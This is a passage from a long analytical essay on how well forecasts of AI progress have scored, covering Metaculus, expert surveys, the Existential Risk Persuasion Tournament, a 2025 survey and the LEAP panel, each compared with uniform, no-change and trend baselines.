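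| Baseline | Chance within about ten years | Metaculus does better if the true chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 1,000 years | 1% | 24% |
| Davidson's central estimate, if no AGI by 2025 | 5% | 32% |
| Uniform over 100 years | 10% | 39% |
| Laplace's rule from 1956 | 12% | 41% |
| Uniform over 30 years | 33% | 55% |
| Flat in the logarithm of the wait, 1 to 100 years | 50% | 63% |
| Coin flip between the next ten years and later | 50% | 63% |

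Someone who thinks the true chance is 50% should therefore agree with Gabriel Mukobi that Metaculus beats a uniform prior over the next century, and with Raveh that it does no better than a coin flip.

A uniform prior suits Mukobi's claim if the person making the claim states the window and checks whether the result holds with a shorter or longer one. A coin flip suits a claim about two particular periods. Davidson's estimate is the best of these baselines for the more interesting claim that forecasters have learned something from AI itself, because it already accounts for the field's age and growth. The estimate ranges from 1% to 18%, so a convincing forecast should do better than both ends.

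For questions that have already resolved, 50% or a flat range is a reasonable minimum baseline, though a forecast of no change or a continuing trend is often harder to beat. Mukobi also claims that it is worth watching how forecasts move. The natural baseline for that claim is the forecast people held before they changed their minds.

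## How Metaculus forecasts on AI have scored

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but many other AI questions on Metaculus have resolved. In 2023, two analyses of those questions reached opposite conclusions about whether the forecasts beat chance. These analyses are the most direct tests so far of Guy Raveh's claim.

Vasco Grilo started the discussion of these scores in March 2023 with a forum post comparing Metaculus's accuracy across topics. The site's track-record page gave the community prediction an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.126 on all yes-or-no questions but 0.237 on those in its "artificial intelligence" category. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who answered either 61% or 39% to every question would score about 0.237. Grilo also calculated the AI score from the raw data for 33 questions and got 0.230.

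Metaculus also had a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records and then moved the result towards 0% or 100% to offset common biases. It scored 0.168 on the same AI category, so how accurate the site seemed depended heavily on which forecast was used. The AGI dates that people usually quote come from the community prediction, which had the worse score.

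When a reader asked how the forecasts did further ahead of the event, Grilo gave these Brier scores for the AI category:

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

The community's scores get worse the further ahead it forecasts, and a year ahead they are no better than a coin flip. But each row covers a different set of questions, because few questions stay open for long. The Metaculus Prediction's scores mostly improve further ahead, presumably because the mix of questions changes, since forecasting shouldn't be easier from further away. The last row covers a single question, on which the community was off by 54 percentage points and the Metaculus Prediction by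 8. AI still looks harder to forecast than most topics, since the community scored 0.145 a year ahead across the whole site, on 334 questions.

### Metaculus's reply

Metaculus (2023) replied on 30 May with an analysis by its staff members Mühlbacher and Scoblic. They added other categories that cover AI, which gave them 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and 88 resolved "continuous" questions, whose answers are numbers or dates. About 2,000 users had made 10,500 forecasts on the yes-or-no questions, and about 1,100 users had made 13,700 on the continuous ones. Lower scores are better in both rows.

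| Type of question | Score used | Baseline | Metaculus Prediction | Community prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | Brier | 0.25 (always 50%) | 0.182 | 0.207 |
| Continuous | CRPS | 0.172 (uniform distribution) | 0.103 | 0.096 |

Metaculus objected that the figure of 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions, but the subset was not small, since Grilo's table includes 46 yes-or-no questions. If all of them are among the 64, the other 18 must have averaged about 0.13 to bring the overall score down to 0.207.

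Mühlbacher and Scoblic also argued that even an excellent forecaster can score badly on hard questions. Someone who says $p$ when the true chance is $p$ has an expected Brier score of

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

which is worse than 0.207 whenever the true chance is between about 30% and 70%. They then simulated the 64 questions many times, letting each turn out yes with the probability that the community had given it on average. The community is perfectly calibrated in these simulations by construction, and it still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Since the data can't rule out perfect calibration, they concluded, nobody can call the forecasts "near chance".

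That conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who answers 50% to every question can be perfectly calibrated yet does no better than chance. The simulation shows only that a score of 0.207 isn't evidence of poor calibration. Luck typically moves the average score over 64 unrelated questions by roughly 0.025, so a forecaster with no real advantage over answering 50% would still lead by at least 0.043, as Metaculus did, about one time in twenty. The yes-or-no result favours Metaculus but isn't decisive.

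The result for continuous questions is much firmer. Mühlbacher and Scoblic used bootstrapping to see how much the average depends on the particular mix of questions, repeatedly drawing 88 questions at random from the original 88 and allowing repeats. The community did as badly as the uniform distribution in fewer than one draw in a thousand. Bootstrapping treats the questions as unrelated, but many AI questions depend on the same trends, so the chance of a fluke is somewhat higher than that, though probably still low.

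### Where 0.172 comes from

We can check the baseline by working out what a uniform forecast should score. Rescale each question's range so that it runs from 0 to 1, and call the outcome $o$. A uniform forecast gives a probability of $x$ to the outcome being below $x$. The right answer turns out to be 0 for every $x$ below $o$ and 1 for every $x$ above it, so the squared gap is $x^2$ up to $o$ and $(1-x)^2$ after it. Adding these up gives

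$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^o x^2\,dx + \int_o^1 (1-x)^2\,dx = \frac{o^3 + (1-o)^3}{3}$$

This is 1/12, or about 0.083, if the outcome is in the middle of the range, and 1/3 if it is at either end. If outcomes land evenly across the range, the average is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{o^3 + (1-o)^3}{3}\,do = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac14 + \frac14\right) = \frac16 \approx 0.167$$

The actual figure was 0.172, so outcomes landed slightly further from the middle of their ranges than an even scatter would put them.

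By the same formula, if a forecaster correctly rules out part of the range and spreads the probability evenly over the rest, the CRPS shrinks in proportion to the range that remains. Someone who could rule out 42% of every range, and knew nothing else, would average $0.58 \times 1/6$, or about 0.097, which is close to the community's 0.096. So the community clearly beat the uniform distribution, but matching its score doesn't require very much knowledge.

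### How well the reply holds up

Metaculus averaged each forecast's score over the whole time from the first prediction until the question closed. Many questions get easier during that time, since it is usually fairly clear in May whether something will happen by June. A forecaster who said 50% for the first 83% of that time and then learned the answer would have an average score of $0.83 \times 0.25$, or about 0.207, the same as the community's. In principle, the community's whole lead over always saying 50% could have come from the last sixth of the time each question was open.

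In July 2021, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, scored the Metaculus community on 41 yes-or-no AI questions, using only the forecast that stood a quarter of the way through each question's life. The Brier score was 0.203, about the same as in Metaculus's later analysis. But the median horizon was only 77 days, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts made years ahead.

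The 50% baseline has a more serious problem in Dillon's data, where only 11 of the 41 developments happened. According to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve yes. Someone who gave every development in Dillon's set a 30% chance would have scored 0.197 and beaten the community. On Grilo's AI questions, about 37% of which resolved yes, forecasting 30% every time would have scored about 0.236, roughly level with the community's 0.230 or 0.237.

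So there is very little evidence that the community prediction on yes-or-no AI questions reflected more than a general sense of how often such questions turn out yes. Raveh's claim is stronger here than Metaculus acknowledged in its reply. There is better evidence of skill for the Metaculus Prediction, which scored 0.168 and 0.182.

The continuous questions have a similar problem, because their baseline is a uniform distribution over a range chosen by the question writers. If the range for a company's value next year runs from zero to five times its value today, a forecast of roughly no change will usually do much better than the uniform distribution, even if the forecaster has no insight into AI. Metaculus showed that its users could narrow down the writers' ranges, but it didn't compare their forecasts with ones that assume no change or continue a trend.

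Metaculus was also judging its own forecasts. A commenter on the forum version of its reply pointed out this conflict of interest and asked for the data and analysis. Mühlbacher pointed them to the site's public data feed and offered to send the code, which was part of a larger project and needed tidying. Metaculus's AI questions covered funding, legislation, export bans, company strategy and the popularity of research fields, as well as what AI systems could do. Metaculus acknowledged that a good record across all of these wouldn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular question, such as the date of AGI, which it said matters more for decisions.

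### Too fast or too slow?

Dillon mainly wanted to know whether forecasters expected AI to progress faster or slower than it did. On the 41 yes-or-no questions, the community's probabilities implied that about 17 developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the questions were unrelated and the probabilities right, 11 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. But as Dillon noted, progress in AI tends to speed up or slow down across many questions at once, so a shortfall of that size is more likely than that.

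Date questions are harder to interpret. Only 7 of 41 had resolved, and in 6 of those the event came earlier than forecasters expected. Even unbiased forecasts would produce this pattern, because events that come late haven't happened yet when somebody checks. Dillon therefore looked at all the date questions, including the unresolved ones, and asked how many should have resolved by then. Forecasters had given 11 events at least a 25% chance of happening by that point. Their probabilities implied that at least about six of the 11 would happen, and four did.

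Progress was faster than forecast on eight of the 16 numeric questions and slower on the other eight, so the forecasts did not lean in either direction. They were, however, severely overconfident. Half of the outcomes should have fallen between the forecasts' lower and upper quartiles, but only two did. If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the questions unrelated, two or fewer would fall in that range about 0.2% of the time. Both that did were on questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic, which people can mostly answer by extending a trend.

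According to Dillon, there is only weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. Some of the misses had little to do with how capable AI was. On one benchmark, scores improved less than forecasters expected, apparently because nobody had tried to raise them. In another case, researchers met the technical target but hadn't submitted the result to a journal, which the question required. Similar problems could delay the resolution of Metaculus's AGI questions, which depend on somebody running unusual tests on a single system.

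The record was also incomplete. Someone who had written many of the AI questions told Dillon that up to 40 overdue ones would be resolved within weeks, but eighteen months later they still hadn't been, so we don't know how the community would have scored on them.

### The AI Progress tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for good forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023, using the Metaculus Prediction when each question closed rather than an average over the question's life. Many of these questions closed long before the answer was known.

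The forecasts' average log score was 0.70 bits better than that of a uniform distribution over each question's range, which means they typically gave the true value about 1.6 times as much probability. About 70% of the forecasts beat the uniform distribution. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance", and noted that the average for all continuous questions on the site was 2.17 bits.

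Mühlbacher thought this was too harsh. Suppose somebody knows the exact odds for the total of two fair dice. Their forecast gives the actual total more probability than a uniform distribution does only when the total is from 5 to 9, which happens two-thirds of the time. So even a perfect forecaster can beat the uniform distribution less often than Metaculus did. The perfect dice forecast also leads by only 0.19 bits on average, so the size of a lead depends as much on the question as on the forecaster. Mühlbacher also objected to the comparison with 2.17 bits, because most Metaculus questions close much nearer to their resolution, when forecasters have more information. Prieto accepted both points and concluded that forecasts should be compared with the most informative prior available.

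Prieto found no bias towards fast or slow progress across all the questions combined, but forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The biggest errors about computing power came from a temporary rise in the price of graphics chips, which Prieto put down to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Prieto was about 80% confident that forecasters really had underestimated benchmark progress, but expected them to learn from the mistake.

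One benchmark question shows how much overconfidence can hurt a forecast's score. The question was what the best score would be in June 2021 on a test of recognising objects in images. Forecasters expected almost no change from the existing record, so the forecast's median was 57.4, with half of its probability between 57.3 and 57.6. A month after the question closed, a new paper raised the record to 58.7. The median was only about 2% too low, but the forecast scored 2.6 bits worse than the uniform distribution.

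For AGI, the most relevant result is how accuracy changed with how far away the answer was. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts did worse when the answer was about two years away than when it was less than a year away. But the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 0.002 bits per day to a gain of 0.002, or about 0.7 bits a year in either direction. The data are compatible with forecasters losing their entire average lead when the answer is a year further away, and also with their losing none of it.

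Forecasts in a smaller series from late 2019 and early 2020 scored better. The forecasters, a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 bits on continuous questions, but only 11 of those questions had resolved.

### The record since 2023

Metaculus said in 2023 that it planned further analyses of its accuracy, but its analysis from that year still appears to be the latest to cover only AI questions. The newer evidence consists of individual results and scores for the whole site.

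Forecasters again underestimated progress on benchmarks in two date questions that have resolved since then. On *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics?* (qumeric, 2022), the community's date was November 2025, but the question resolved almost ten months earlier, in February. A 2024 question asked when an AI would reach 85% on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning. The median was July 2026 and the lower quartile June 2025, but the question resolved in December 2024. Only four people contributed to that forecast, and both questions have the selection problem that Dillon described. The community's 2023 date for "weakly general" AI, by contrast, was too early.

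*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) scored the community across the whole site, on 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025 and had at least 20 forecasters. The community's average Brier score was 0.084, far better than the 0.161 to 0.183 of three language models on the same questions. The community's score is probably for its final forecasts. If so, the fair comparison is with the 0.092 that Grilo reported for all topics at resolution, and the site seems to be about as accurate as it was in 2023. This doesn't show that its AI forecasts have improved, because in 2023 its overall score was already good while its score on AI was poor.

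Language models may now produce some of the community's forecasts. Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT, to see whether the community had started copying language models. The community's forecasts did move in the models' direction, but a general movement towards the right answer could explain that. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out some copying. Metaculus now publishes mostly on how well AI systems forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which brings together eleven of its analyses, compares AI systems with the community prediction and reports that the best were close to matching it by May.

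A much better test of Raveh's claim is now possible. Metaculus has about 22,000 questions on all topics, according to its *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, so several hundred on AI may well have resolved. With 400 yes-or-no questions, luck would typically move the average Brier score by about 0.01 instead of 0.025, and a lead of 0.043 over a coin flip would be hard to attribute to luck. The test would be more informative still if it scored the forecasts as they stood a year before resolution and compared them with the usual share of questions that resolve yes.

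## How surveys, panels and tournaments on AI have scored

Surveys and panels that ask about AGI usually also ask about nearer events, many of which have since happened or failed to happen by the forecast date. Their track records cover fewer questions than Metaculus's, but they include forecasts by AI researchers. The researchers' 2016 forecasts at first looked about as likely to be too early as too late. Forecasts made since 2022 have mostly underestimated progress.

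### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers about HLMI and 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. Each researcher saw only a subset of the milestones, so some milestones received as few as 24 answers.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander concluded in 2023 that the researchers had got the pace of progress "just right". By his count, 11 milestones had happened. Six had arrived before the median forecast date and six were late, although his table has at least seven late ones. Only one forecast was badly wrong. The researchers had been 90% sure that AI would master Angry Birds by 2022, and it hadn't. Their date for AI writing a history essay, 2023, was exactly right.

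That last success depends on how the survey asked the question. The 2023 date comes from respondents who gave a year for each fixed probability. When Grace and colleagues pooled these answers with those from respondents who gave a probability for each fixed year, the date was 2026.

The score also depends on who judges the essays. The survey counted a milestone as feasible once a leading lab could reach it within a year if it chose to, even if no one had done so. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities judged that 10 milestones had happened, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and the history essay wasn't among the 10. One reader of the post asked a friend who teaches history to mark ChatGPT's essay on whaling and the industrial revolution, and the friend gave it 5 out of 9.

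Levermore then calculated Brier scores for the forecasts and for several altered versions of them:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' actual forecasts | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.26 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| The same dates, shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |
| 50% for every milestone | 0.25 |

The score was 0.19 until Levermore reconsidered two milestones, on playing StarCraft and on explaining a computer's moves. Counting the history essay as a success would worsen the score by about another 0.025, because Levermore's method assumed the researchers had given that milestone only a 10% chance.

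Levermore scored the forecasts as of five and a half years after the survey. A uniform prior over a hundred years gives every milestone a 5.5% chance of happening by then, which scores 0.28, clearly worse than the researchers' forecasts. But a uniform prior over twenty years scores 0.22, almost as good as the researchers' score. Giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that had happened by then, scores about the same.

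The researchers therefore had a good idea of how many milestones would be reached, but it is less clear that they knew which ones. Levermore took the poor score of the shuffled dates as slight evidence that they knew, but shuffled the dates only once. Over all possible shuffles, the average score is about 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts. Progress was faster than the researchers expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics.

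When Grace's team repeated the questions in 2022, the answers were much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived before the new median dates and none arrived on time or late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, respondents expected an AI to beat champion poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, and respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

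Alexander suspects that respondents predicted about the same wait for moderately hard tasks in both surveys. If AI first manages a task in 2023, a predicted wait of seven years is exactly right in 2016 but six years too long in 2022. If he is right, the researchers' success in the first survey was due in good part to luck.

Respondents to the first survey expected 20 of the 32 milestones to happen within ten years, which have now passed. Alexander judged that nine of the 20 had happened by 2023. Several more probably have since, such as translating as well as an amateur fluent in both languages.

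The biggest errors were in mathematics. The pooled median forecast was 34 years for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates, and 43 years for it to routinely and autonomously prove theorems worthy of top journals. AI has almost certainly passed the Putnam milestone, more than twenty years early, since AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The research milestone is harder to judge because the AI must also come up with the theorems, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

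On the Putnam milestone, the researchers did worse than a uniform prior. The half who supplied years gave AI a 10% chance of reaching it by 2031, and so a smaller chance by 2026, whereas a uniform prior over the century from 2016 gives 10% by 2026. The 2022 survey had the worse record overall but was much better on mathematics. Its median was 2027 for the Putnam, down from 2051, and 2037 for publishable research, down from 2066.

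### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute gathered more careful forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made individual forecasts, then revised them over four stages while arguing in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that helped other people forecast better. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's mind much in those four months.

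By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved. In the table, MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY is a test of understanding long passages.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
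|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad takes place once a year, and there were three between the end of the tournament and August 2025. A uniform prior over the next hundred olympiads, an arbitrary window, therefore gives those three a combined probability of 3%. The superforecasters, at 2.3%, scored 0.4 bits worse than this prior, and the domain experts scored 1.5 bits better. The difference between 2.3% and 3% is tiny, but the superforecasters had spent months on these questions, and the prior required no knowledge of AI.

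If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' a chance of about 1 in 500. The true odds weren't that extreme, because better language models raised all four results together, so the table is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier forecasting contest on AI benchmarks, which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark in that contest, and the superforecasters were the furthest off. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

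The tournament's participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They underestimated the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Participants also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, by a factor of more than thirty.

### No change and the continuing trend

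Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. Under the no-change rule, the forecast for any future date is today's value. Under the trend rule, the value keeps growing at its recent rate:

$$\text{no change: } \hat{x}_{t+h} = x_t \qquad\qquad \text{trend: } \hat{x}_{t+h} = x_t + gh$$

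Here $x_t$ is the current value, $g$ is its recent increase per year, and $h$ is the number of years ahead. Suppose an index was 100 last year and is 110 now. The no-change forecast for two years from now is 110, and the trend forecast is 130.

These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

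Timeline forecasts are usually medians or averages of many people's answers, so this result supports pooling answers. It also provides a harder test than the uniform prior, because a group can beat the uniform prior and still do no better than extending a trend line. Participants' short-run accuracy in the tournament had no clear relation to their beliefs about long-run risks.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

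The website AI Digest ran a survey on progress during 2025, with questions on benchmarks, risks and revenue. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Most had heard of it through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they weren't typical AI researchers.

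Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The table covers the four benchmarks scored in percentages: SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems), Cybench (cybersecurity contests), OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics). The last three columns show the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better, calculated as if respondents had been certain of the median.

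| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | CRPS of median | CRPS of uniform, 0–100% | CRPS of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

On average, the medians score 0.10, the uniform distribution 0.15 and the no-change rule 0.40 (lower is better). The medians' lead comes almost entirely from FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. Respondents could have scored less badly on Cybench by giving ranges, as some did.

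The no-change rule beat individual forecasters in the tournament, but it does much worse than a uniform distribution on these AI benchmarks because scores rose so fast. Although the rule is a good baseline for the price of hydrogen, beating it on these benchmarks shows only that a forecaster expected progress to continue.

On a fifth benchmark, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, the median forecast was 1.1 and the actual result was 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts. The respondents who gave ranges were also well calibrated. About 81% of their 80% intervals on the five benchmarks contained the right answer. They were far better calibrated than the Metaculus community was on the numeric questions that Charles Dillon examined in 2021.

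The survey's median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, but mainly because two opposite errors nearly cancelled, which makes its accuracy less impressive. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it had scored about 24% on the benchmark, where the previous best was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was lower than the score o3 had already reached. Epoch AI puts that median about 30 points too low and the later respondents' median about 10 points too high.

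Progress also fell short of some forecasts. The SWE-bench Verified score finished seven points below the median forecast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found a similar error in *AI 2027*, which had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Respondents also predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, about three times the actual share.

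Respondents did worst on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the companies were earning about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold from that correct figure, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, so starting from $6.4 billion would have led them to forecast at most about $19 billion.

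The survey's respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in three areas. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to conclude much.

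Epoch AI concluded that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on AI's effects in the world. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later.

### The LEAP panel and the Riemann hypothesis

The LEAP panel is only about 18 months old, so most of its questions are still open. One of the first was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them when the panel answered in 2025.

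In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the 339 experts gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the seven problems. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

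The panel's median expert had therefore given a 10% chance to something that happened within about a year and a half. A uniform prior over the century from mid-2025 gives 2.5% by the end of 2027 and about 15% by 2040. The experts' forecast scored about two bits better than the prior on either date, although they had thought AI would probably need until the 2030s. Some of the most cautious quarter, who gave 30% or less by 2040, also beat the prior.

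AI researchers surveyed by Grace's team in December 2024 expected a much longer wait. Todd reports that their median answer to a similar question, about when AI would solve an unsolved problem, was about 2054. Todd, who has been on the LEAP panel since August 2025, gave a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, well above the uniform prior's 2.5%. He now calls his estimate "woefully off".

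Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has stricter criteria. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof probably won't settle this question, even if it makes another group's forecast look much too late.

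LEAP also asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public.

When LEAP sent out the question in April, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured one of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That nearly reached the experts' forecast for the end of December and exceeded the public's.

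The experts' forecast that the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies that it doubles about every seven months. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were already using much faster rates for METR's measurements in their own forecasts. Both versions of the trend rule also give faster growth than the experts forecast. If the horizon doubles every five and a half months, it reaches about 4.3 hours by the end of the year, and if it doubles every four months, it reaches about 6.4. Todd forecast six hours and said in October that this seemed to be on track.

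### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Todd compared forecasts with outcomes in October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
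|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd); 75% by 2030 (LEAP's median expert) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
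| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still much too low. Forecasts within each group also varied widely around the median. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030.

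Forecasters did better on AI's wider effects. Most, including Todd, expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

Todd gives two reasons for forecasting slower progress than occurred. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, Todd misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% may later double from 10% to 20%, but someone who thinks in percentage points will expect it to go from 10% to 12%. So the trend rule depends on the choice of scale, just as a uniform prior does.

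Todd mostly compared medians with outcomes instead of calculating proper scores, so it is hard to say how much better one group did than another. The timing also favours Todd's conclusion. Several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026 and Todd was writing in October, when AI could already have beaten a forecast but couldn't yet have missed one. Charles Dillon's date questions on Metaculus had the same problem. The timing doesn't affect the benchmark results, because AI passed those forecasts by a wide margin and well ahead of time.

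### How a forecast can be too late and still beat a uniform prior

Since 2022, researchers, superforecasters and the public have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The evidence is less varied than one would expect from so many surveys, because many of the questions concern mathematics and programming, where language models have improved fastest. Forecasters who expected too little progress still often beat a uniform prior, because that prior usually implies even less.

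Whether they do depends on how much probability they leave for early dates, not on how wrong their median is. Suppose two forecasters both say that an event is as likely as not within twenty years, and it happens in the second year. One gives it the same chance every year until it happens, which works out at about 3.4%. The other is sure that nothing will happen soon and spreads only 1% over the first ten years. Against a uniform prior over a century, their leads in bits are

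$$\log_2\frac{3.3}{1} \approx 1.7 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.1}{1} \approx -3.3$$

Both medians are 18 years too late, but one forecaster comfortably beats the uniform prior and the other loses badly.

The next table makes the same comparison for the forecasts about mathematics, and adds a uniform prior over twenty years.

| Forecast | Chance given | Lead over 100-year prior (bits) | Lead over 20-year prior (bits) |
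|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | −0.4 | −2.7 |
| Domain experts: olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| LEAP's median expert: help with a Millennium problem by 2027 | 10% | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Todd: a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 | 7% | +1.5 | −0.8 |

Three of the four forecasters beat the uniform prior over a hundred years, but none beat the one over twenty years. Nobody in 2022 had an obvious reason to choose twenty years over a hundred.

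Something surprising also happened on each of these questions, which favors any forecast that gave the surprise a higher chance. A fair comparison has to include the times when nothing happened. The LEAP experts gave a 10% chance that an AI would help to solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. One did, so their forecast scored two bits better than the century-long prior. If none had, it would have scored only about 0.1 bits worse. Their forecast therefore had the better expected score as long as the true chance was above about 5%.

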